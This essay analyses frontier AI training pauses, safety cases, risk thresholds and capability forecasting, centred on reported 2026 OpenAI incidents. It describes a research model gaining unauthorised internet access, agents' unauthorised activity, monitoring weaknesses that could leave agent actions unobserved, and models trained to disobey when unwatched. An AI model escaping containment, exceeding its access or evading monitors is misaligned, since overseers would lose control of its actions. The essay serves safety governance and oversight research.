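On September 20, OpenAI halted training again. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's research models had gained limited internet access, and that the company said it had contained the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. One was in widely used software, whose maintainers have since released an update.

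Training resumed on October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models and now bars internet access during frontier training.

This restart was better justified than the one in August, because OpenAI had attacked the defences with the kind of system they were meant to contain. But the company had also tightened its network isolation before August 28, and a research model still got online within about three weeks. The August requirements were either incomplete or not yet in force everywhere.

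### The stops as decision gates

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Set beforehand? | Stated basis for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-running model | Misbehaviour during use | No | Better results on replayed failures |
| Research workloads with tools, July | The Hugging Face incident | No | Review of each workload |
| Astra work below the new security standard, August | Critical ability not ruled out | Yes | Meeting the standard |
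| RL on models for release, two weeks | The incident and rising capabilities | In part | Stronger environments, wider monitoring |
| Largest RL run, until August 28 | The incident and rising capabilities | In part | New requirements in place |
| Frontier training, September 20 to October 1 | A model gained internet access | At most for the workload concerned | Flaws fixed, internet access barred |

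Only the August 7 stop clearly began with a threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance. It is also the clearest case of a stop that came before the model had done any known harm. The stops that followed an event could only prevent a repetition. This is a small record from one company, but it supports writing down the trigger in advance.

The conditions for restarting were weaker than the triggers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August that pacing means giving oneself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether ten more days were enough, because the company had not said how much evidence of alignment it wanted. It could have set a threshold, such as fewer than one attempt at unauthorised access in 10,000 tasks. Showing this with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 independent tasks without an attempt, and smaller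 runs might well provide that many.

Outsiders could check some of what happened in July but little of what came after. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the models had behaved. Redwood Research says that confirming OpenAI's own report was not part of their task, and that OpenAI redacted some information from the published account.

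In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but BNN Bloomberg reported in October that they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the evidence behind the August restart.

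OpenAI has moved away from continuing by default. On September 28, with training still halted, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

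## Stopping until safety has been shown

OpenAI's September proposal would keep a large run stopped until the developer had given good reasons to continue. Before the proposal, a large run normally went ahead unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", but doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

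The argument for making "no" the default is that some failures may be impossible to repair. Although a developer that can repair any harm a model does can continue until something goes wrong and learn from it, the absence of warnings is not enough to justify continuing when a single failure could be final, because the first clear warning may be that failure.

A lack of warnings may also mean that nobody has looked. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) describes how an American company in 1937 checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance of a new liquid form of a common drug, then shipped 633 crates of it. Nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

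Past success can mislead people too. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged the seals in shuttle boosters on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman warned that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the damage.

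Wasil and colleagues would therefore require AI developers to show regulators that each kind of severe risk is below a set limit. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for loss of control and for biological weapons, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. American nuclear regulators already require a reactor's designers to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar call from OpenAI's former safety lead.

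Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, complained that company policies such as Anthropic's presume a model safe until auditors show it is dangerous. That became less true of Anthropic in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was below each threshold.

### The break-even probability

Whether "no" is the right default depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, B the net gain from finishing a safe model, and L the loss from finishing a dangerous one. Both B and L leave out money that the developer has already spent. Finishing the run is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and abandoning it is worth nothing, so the developer should continue only if

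p < B/(B + L)

In the three-stage example, the developer still has 60 to pay at the gate after the second stage. A safe model is worth 200 and a dangerous one causes a loss of 400, so B is 140, L is 460 and the limit is 23%. Before the run, with all 100 still to pay and no later gate, B is 100, L is 500 and the limit is 17%. A 20% chance of danger was therefore too high to start that run but low enough to finish it.

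If the harm is a hundred times larger, L is 40,060 and the limit falls to 0.35%.

The developer needs a default because the evidence usually supports only a range for p, and the right default for the same range can change with L. Suppose experts' estimates run from 1% to 10%. If L is 460, the whole range is below the limit, so the developer can continue while the experts disagree. If L is 40,060, the whole range is above the limit, and the developer should stop until new evidence lowers the estimates.

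The limit is stricter still if the developer can learn something by holding the run. Suppose a hold costs d and reveals for certain whether the model is dangerous. The hold avoids an expected loss of pL, so the developer should finish the run immediately only if p is below d/L. If d is 10, the limit falls from 23% to 2.2% in the original example, and from 0.35% to 0.025% with the larger harm. A hold that reveals less would justify a limit between the two limits in each case.

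### What tests would have to show

The imperfect test in the three-stage example catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A model that passes still has a 7.7% chance of being dangerous, which is below the higher limit of 23% but 22 times the lower limit of 0.35%. To meet the lower limit while still wrongly flagging 10% of safe models, the test would have to catch 98.7% of dangerous ones.

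Four tests of the original quality would also be enough if their errors were independent. A model that passed all four would have a 0.31% chance of being dangerous, although about a third of safe models would fail at least one. But if 2% of dangerous models would pass every test, perhaps because the capability has not yet appeared, no number of tests could bring the chance that a passing model is dangerous below about 0.5%.

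A developer could not establish such a low probability from its track record either. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.35% of comparable models are dangerous, it would need a record of about 860 such models, none of them dangerous. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000. Testers can give one model thousands of tasks, but the results are evidence only about that model under those conditions.

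No present test can support a probability this low by itself, but a developer might be able to support it by combining a test with containment. If a dangerous model can do its harm only by breaking out of the training environment, containment that holds against about 96% of dangerous models would be enough to justify continuing after the imperfect test, even with the larger harm. The developer could not simply infer that figure from ordinary security tests, because models with dangerous hacking ability are the most likely to break out.

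### Checking the run against a forecast

Salvador's scheme adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying new types of aircraft. A new federal agency would oversee any run that a company expects to use more than 10²⁶ operations. The scheme has five phases, from early design to the period after release, and the company would need the agency's approval to move from one to the next.

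Before training, the company applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the data, the timetable, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also forecasts the model's test scores at a series of saved checkpoints, gives a tolerance range for each, and explains its reasoning, which might be based on scaling laws or results from earlier models. If the agency can't verify that the reasoning is sound, it will probably refuse the application.

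During the run, the company tests each checkpoint and compares the results with the forecast. Suppose it predicted that the model would solve 15–25% of a set of hacking tasks a third of the way through training, and 40% at the end. If the model already solves 35% at the one-third checkpoint, the company must revise its later forecasts. If it now expects 70% at the end, the agency requires stronger safety measures and security. A board of officials and independent experts can pause the run if the new forecast would probably not have won approval. The board can also pause it in extreme cases, such as when a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training and is still improving fast.

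This comparison can reveal a problem before the model reaches any dangerous level. A score of 35% may be harmless, but it shows that the company doesn't know how capable the model will become, and the agency approved the safeguards assuming that it did. The company also has some reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high means paying for safeguards it doesn't need, and forecasting too low risks a pause.

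A company could avoid surprises by asking for very wide ranges. Salvador would allow these for unusually novel models but expects the company to narrow them during training. The agency could also base the required safeguards on the top of each range, so that a company asking for a wide range would need stronger safeguards.

The more serious weakness is that nobody can set a tolerance range for an ability nobody has thought of. Salvador acknowledges that forecasting abilities from loss may miss abilities that emerge suddenly. Salvador also expected the largest future models to exceed the compute threshold, but Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier that year had stayed below it.

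Salvador suggests that a first version of the scheme might require approval only before a model goes on the market. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI requested something similar in September 2026, including independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment. A gate at deployment would have missed the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach.

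### A safety case at every gate

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the US government takes control of developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The proposal takes no position on whether the government should do this. It places gates at four points:

- before pretraining
- after pretraining, before any further training
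- before staff use the model for their own work
- whenever the model would gain access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each gate, a separate risk team estimates the probability of each catastrophic outcome if the project continues to the next gate. The technical team presents a safety case, which includes an emergency plan. A board of technical experts then votes, and the project stops unless a supermajority agrees to continue.

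Between gates, any member of the technical staff can halt a run through a duty officer. That officer has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Extending the halt requires approval from increasingly senior people, and restarting the run requires another safety case.

These gates come at sensible points, including the start of RL, but an RL run may last for months without reaching another gate. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation before continuing a run could fill this gap if the company also said how often it would have to renew the documentation.

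Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Whether a developer can pass the gate depends on what it has to prove. If nobody can meet the standard, a critic might object that the gate amounts to a ban.

*Safety Cases* (2024) divides arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent one. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause one even if it could. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

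An inability argument is the simplest for a finished model, but it is weak at a mid-run gate because the next stage of training may add the missing ability. Further training can also change how a model behaves, which weakens a trustworthiness argument. Wasil and colleagues suggest a demanding test for the tools a trustworthiness argument would need. Developers would receive, for example, 100 models that behave identically, some of them trained to disobey when nobody is watching, and would have to identify the disobedient models from their internal workings. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from this kind of research that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

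Control arguments are more promising for training. The developer has to show that no ability the model could plausibly gain before the next gate would let it escape its restrictions, which does not require predicting every ability it may gain. This is easier for a short stage on an isolated network than for a long one with many tools. It is still difficult, as OpenAI found when a research model got online three weeks after the company had tightened its isolation. A safety case therefore looks achievable for some short stages of training, but probably not yet for a long RL run with broad access to tools.

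### Halting the whole field

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty that would apply the default to every developer at once. Led by the United States and China, the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is already above the proposed limit. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because they could produce much more capable models within the limit.

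Scher and colleagues give three reasons for not waiting for clearer signs of danger. Nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as further training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. More chips will also have spread around the world by then, making them harder to track.

The halt could last for decades. Governments might lift it after years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues also suggest waiting for broad agreement that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project to continue development. Until then, a developer could not proceed with a large run, even with an excellent safety case for it. The halt would avoid case-by-case judgements that nobody can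 yet make well, but it would also stop some safe runs.

Stopping safe runs means losing or delaying their benefits, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up some beneficial uses of AI. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but benefits that require more capable general models would have to wait. If L includes harm to everyone, B should include these benefits to everyone. If society would gain ten times as much as the developer in the example, B is 1,400 and the limit with the larger harm rises from 0.35% to 3.4%.

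Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. The break-even rule would justify accepting that chance only if the gain from finishing were at least a ninth as large as the loss from extinction. It is hard to argue that the gain is that large if a halt would only delay it. A better reason to continue would be that the chance is far below 10%, or that the halt would never end. The disagreement about benefits is therefore largely about how likely disaster is and how long a halt would last.

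### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

The break-even probability is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold is an ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using the two together. Risk thresholds concern the harm itself, but developers can measure capabilities much more reliably.

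Under this approach, a developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm. From this it would work out the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without more safeguards. Testers would then check during the run whether the model has reached that threshold.

Suppose the limit on the annual risk of a catastrophic biological attack made possible by the model is 1 in 10,000. If there is a 1% chance each year that a group will attempt such an attack, the model may raise the group's chance of success by at most one percentage point. The developer would set the threshold at the test score that corresponds to this increase. But if the chance of an attempt is really 10%, the permitted increase is only 0.1 percentage points, and the threshold based on the first estimate is much too high.

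Koessler and colleagues say that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are so uncertain. There are few past incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company that must stay below a risk limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate each step towards an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it.

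When the possible harm is very large, a developer should treat an estimate above the limit as a good reason to stop, but should not rely on an estimate slightly below the limit as a reason to continue if it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

A risk threshold also needs a unit. American aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators set their limits per plant per year. For AI, a limit on each run may allow too much risk overall. If companies complete 20 runs a year and each has a 0.35% chance of producing a dangerous model, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 50%. A regulator worried about a single irreparable failure would have to limit the total risk and divide it among the runs.

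Developers have made little progress in defining how much risk they will accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they still mostly use capability thresholds that do not specify how likely or severe the harm would be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company promised to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level but did not define that level.

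### Keeping approval from becoming routine

Without a stated limit on risk, a safety case can become a formality. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds and judge their own safeguards sufficient. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends separating these roles, so that governments decide how much risk is tolerable and developers prove that they stay within that limit.

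Outside approval can also become routine. Salvador warns that a list of highly specific requirements may miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety. Aircraft certification relies on such lists, including a rule that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after a landing. Engineers know from long experience why that matters and how to test it. AI regulators have no such experience, so Salvador suggests that they start with broader principles and add detailed rules as they learn.

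A streak of approved runs that end safely could also make a board overconfident. Even if each run had a 2% chance of disaster, there would be a 36% chance of getting through 50 in a row without a disaster. The board should therefore demand the same standard of evidence for the fifty-first run as for the first.

Deadlines also create a risk that a training run will go ahead before regulators have finished reviewing it. Under the American drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug if regulators did not reject it within 60 days. After thalidomide caused birth defects, Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962 and required clinical trials. AI regulators would face similar time pressure from companies with expensive chips standing idle. If the default is "no", regulators must treat any application they have not finished reviewing as refused.

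## Whether dangerous capabilities arrive without warning

A safety case for the next stage of a run has to cover whatever the model might learn during that stage. This is much easier if warning signs appear before new capabilities do. People who say there are no such signs may mean any of three things, and each, if true, would make a different kind of gate ineffective.

One claim is that small models lack an ability and large ones have it, with no partial ability at sizes in between. If so, small trial runs give no sign of the ability, and a developer can't use them to set a limit before the large run begins. Tests during the large run might still detect it, because it could take weeks to develop.

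Another claim is that an ability appears abruptly within a single training run. If that happens, periodic tests give no warning when the whole change falls between two of them. A safety margin doesn't help either, because the model reaches the alarm level and the dangerous level at almost the same time.

The last claim is that an ability grows steadily but arrives sooner than everybody expects. An ordinary test with a safety margin catches such an ability in time. Plans that depend on a date, such as a schedule for building safeguards, still fail.

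### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls abilities "emergent" if large models have them and smaller ones lack them, and it gives dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then scores rose sharply. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at about 10²³ operations. Each score comes from a separate finished model, so the results do not show how quickly the ability developed within any one training run.

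A model's failure at a task does not mean that a similar model trained with more compute will also fail. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a major change of design, using about eight times as much compute.

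In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Many tests give full marks for a perfect answer and nothing for an almost perfect one. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability

p^L

As models grow, p can rise smoothly while p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

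Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When the researchers counted wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. More test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the researchers found that two all-or-nothing measures accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

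Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability small models gave the right answers rose steadily with size while their accuracy stayed near chance. But this did not let the researchers predict the model size at which accuracy would rise.

The scoring method does not explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of partly trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and on a similar Chinese exam. Even on continuous measures, including the probability that a model gave to the correct choice, performance stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve.

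### When the whole task has to succeed

The scoring argument is less comforting for dangerous tasks than for school exams. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed.

| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As accuracy at each step of a twenty-step attack rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of completing the attack rises from about 1% to 36%. An examiner can smooth out this jump by giving partial credit for completed steps, but that doesn't reduce the danger to the network's owner. An attack that fails at the twentieth step may do little damage, so the harm depends on the chance of a complete attack and can rise sharply even when accuracy at each step improves steadily.

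Testers can help the developer detect a dangerous capability early by scoring each step of an attack. Suppose they set 20 attacks of 20 steps each for a model that succeeds at 80% of steps. There is a 79% chance that it completes none of the attacks and looks harmless. If the testers instead put the model back on track after each failed step, the same attacks provide 400 scored steps, enough to measure its success rate per step to within about four percentage points.

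The dangerous level also depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts without getting caught has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once, even if each attempt has only a 1.2% chance.

Real agents don't follow the formula exactly. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5-mini's success rate on one family of tasks fell from 93% at the shortest length to 7% at the longest. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that an older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, solved every task of two or four steps but only about one in eight 16-step tasks. If every step had been equally reliable, one success in eight would imply 88% accuracy per step and only about 60% success on four-step tasks. The model's steps must therefore have become less reliable as the tasks got longer.

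A forecast from short tasks would therefore have overestimated this model. Underestimating a model is more dangerous, and this could happen if a new training method fixed the fault that makes long tasks go wrong. Success on long tasks could then rise sharply while scores on short tasks, already near 100%, hardly changed. Scores on individual steps are a useful early warning, but a gate for a long task must include tests of the whole task.

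### Forecasting from smaller models

Two models that both guess at random may differ in how close they are to learning a task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this difference to make forecasts. They took models that could not yet do a task and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of it. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than ordinary ones, and more examples moved this point further towards weak models. The researchers described the shift with

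E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Extrapolating to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt gives the loss at which ordinary models should acquire the ability.

On four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and grammar, the predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases the researchers made them using models trained with no more than a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. A warning that early would have covered one of the fourfold increases in compute that Anthropic originally allowed between tests.

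For a frontier run, an error of 0.1 could be too large. OpenAI's loss needs to fall only 0.06, from 0.76 to 0.70, to enter the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. This comparison is rough because the two studies measure loss on different text. Snell and colleagues could also check their method against known answers, because larger open models had already acquired all four abilities. A developer using the method to predict a dangerous ability would have no such check, and would have to train models on examples of that ability. It could use weak models on an isolated network, but someone would still have to write the examples.

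Simple extrapolation, without fine-tuning, often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or jumped. The pattern could also depend on details of the experiment, as scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another. A developer should therefore not assume a trend for an ability until it has seen one. The results do not mean that 61% of abilities arrive suddenly, however, since most of the irregular patterns were not jumps.

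Loss is more informative about a model's capabilities when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have predicted those capabilities. A developer can therefore expect no new capabilities at a loss that one of its models has already reached, provided it trains the next model on the same data. This condition is considerably restrictive, because better data contributed more than better methods to the progress that Patel and Han measured. The finding also does not help developers predict capabilities at a loss that no model has reached before.

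### Identical runs with different results

Most studies of scale train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which determines a model's starting weights and the order of its data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

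At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of models that succeeded grew gradually with size, but the most common score jumped once they outnumbered those that failed. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could have seen either a sudden leap or a smooth rise, depending on luck. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

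They found a similar split in a real language model. They reset the last layers of a 500-million-parameter model in 80 different ways, then retrained each version on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of versions scored almost zero on MMLU, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The versions that scored almost zero had not learned to answer in the required format, so this is weaker evidence about complex skills. All the retrained versions of a model three times as large learned the format. Training loss formed a single cluster, so it did not indicate that the scores would split.

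Suppose that at a certain size 30% of runs acquire a dangerous ability. A single trial run has a 70% chance of missing it, and a developer would need nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers can afford nine runs of a small model but not of the full-sized one. A safe first run also doesn't show that a second run on the same plan, or a rerun from an earlier checkpoint, will be safe, so the developer has to test each model it trains.

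Chance may matter less than these experiments suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages in different runs, although some runs differ substantially. Zhao and colleagues studied small models near the threshold for learning a task, where chance should matter most. But a frontier model is always near that threshold for some abilities, perhaps including those that most worry its developer.

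### Changes within a run

The best-documented abrupt change within a run is in induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. A model that has read "Mr Dursley" once can use induction to predict "Dursley" the next time it reads "Mr". *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. After about 1.07 billion tokens of training, the models could barely copy repeated sequences. At the next checkpoint tested, after about 2.1 billion, they copied very well. The whole change happened within one doubling of training, so it could have fallen between two tests if a developer had tested only each time the token count quadrupled.

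Other measurements suggest that such changes are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time. But induction is a basic skill that models acquire early. A complex ability such as hacking draws on many skills, and it may develop more gradually because models may acquire those skills at different times.

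Warning signs can appear inside a model even before an abrupt change. Induction depends on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in random seed, and induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The simpler component formed a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the run. An alarm based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

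Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new runs. It predicted the onset to within a 300-step range in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language. It raised no false alarms in control runs where induction could not develop. Howe next designed a language in which the simpler component was useful on its own, and the rule raised false alarms in all ten control runs. Requiring a second sign, from the model's behaviour, removed these false alarms.

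These are two-layer models, and Howe limits the claim to capabilities whose internal precursors researchers already know. A developer that wanted such an alarm for hacking or pathogen design would first have to find the precursors, then recheck the alarm whenever it changed its training method. In separate experiments, Howe tuned alarms on ordinary runs and then altered the training. Two of the alarms no longer gave any advance warning, including the one that had controlled false alarms best.

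### Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

RL lacked anything like the scaling laws of pretraining until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share it solves before RL. A is the ceiling on R, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), and it closely predicted the model's performance up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

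Predicting performance at double the compute is an easier test late in a run than early, because performance changes less. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. Performance rises from 33% to 40% between 5,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours, but only from 53% to 56% between 50,000 and 100,000. The ceiling is also hard to see early in the run, and it matters a great deal because some methods that look better at first have lower ceilings, as Khatri and colleagues found.

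A developer is unlikely to train a model on biological attacks, so it mainly needs to forecast how reinforcement learning (RL) on other subjects will affect dangerous abilities. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of RL and extrapolating to step 350, nearly twice the compute. For a model trained on mathematics, forecasts for mathematics held up well, but forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable. Training on the same mathematics problems also changed two models' performance in opposite directions on many other tasks.

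Reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics raised one model's success rate on a planning task from 3.8% to 9.9%. A developer tracking only mathematics scores would have missed this gain. Letting the model attempt the planning problems many times before RL could have given a hint, because it already solved 34% of them at least once in 1,024 attempts, and RL can make such rare successes common. But that share rose to 51% after RL, so for at least a sixth of the problems, the model succeeded after RL but had failed in all 1,024 earlier attempts.

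A developer also wants to predict whether training will make a model more inclined to do harm. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions that require predicting such failures from the training data before training begins. Frontier models did poorly when the researchers simply asked them for predictions. The researchers still think that many of these failures can feasibly be forecast for supervised fine-tuning. With RL, a forecaster has less data to read beforehand.

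### Steady progress that forecasters underestimated

Forecasters can be badly wrong even without a sudden jump in capabilities. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risks of language models. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them in a direct comparison.

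A capability that experts associated with a fivefold increase in risk had therefore arrived about five years early. Its early arrival is weak evidence about whether it arrived suddenly. A direct comparison with virologists was enough to detect it, and a developer could have made that comparison at a decision gate.

Forecasts of software skills can draw on a long record. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of work by a human expert. Ajeya Cotra of METR describes a failed forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with wide uncertainty, and Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

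The error came mostly from the assumed rate of growth. At METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, the time horizon would take about 16 months to grow from five hours to 24. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates horizons without timing any humans, found a doubling about every six months, which would reduce that to nearly 14 months. At the tenfold annual growth in the title of a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, it would take about eight. A developer that scheduled its safeguards by the original estimate could be eight months late, although progress had been steady.

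Even a steady trend becomes useless when the test has too few hard tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A developer can use the size of past forecast errors to decide how much margin to leave. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores by testing them on existing models. One method used release date to predict a model's overall user rating, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. Its typical error was about 10 percentage points for the leading models. Suppose a developer wants to act when a model scores 50% on a hacking test, and the forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model has a 16% chance of reaching 50% if its forecast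 is 40%, but only about a 2% chance if its forecast is 30%, so a margin of 20 points would be reasonable.

### Choosing between forecasts and tests

| What the developer wants to predict | Suitable basis for a gate |
|---|---|
| Scores on the subject of RL training, up to twice the compute already used | Forecast |
| Skills that current models partly have and that have improved steadily, such as software engineering | Forecast with a wide margin, confirmed by tests |
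| Skills at which current models score zero | Direct tests during the run |
| Effects of RL on other subjects | Direct tests during the run |
| Abilities that nobody has thought to test | Neither; containment |

Most of the dangerous capabilities developers worry about belong in the middle three rows. Hacking belongs in the second row when it means solving known kinds of exercises, for which there are benchmarks with past results. Inventing new attacks on hardened targets, which is part of OpenAI's Critical level, belongs in the third row until models begin to succeed at some of the steps.

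A forecast is still worth making when it is too weak to replace a test, because it can cover abilities that appear after the test. In the three-stage example, the run was worth only 1.0 when half of the dangerous models developed their capability after the gate. Suppose the developer instead relies on a forecast made before the run, which identifies only half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The run is then worth

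0.72 × 100 − 0.10 × 500 = 22

With both the forecast and the later test, it is worth about 28 if their errors are independent. A forecast of danger can be enough reason not to start, but a developer should still test the model if the forecast says it will be safe.

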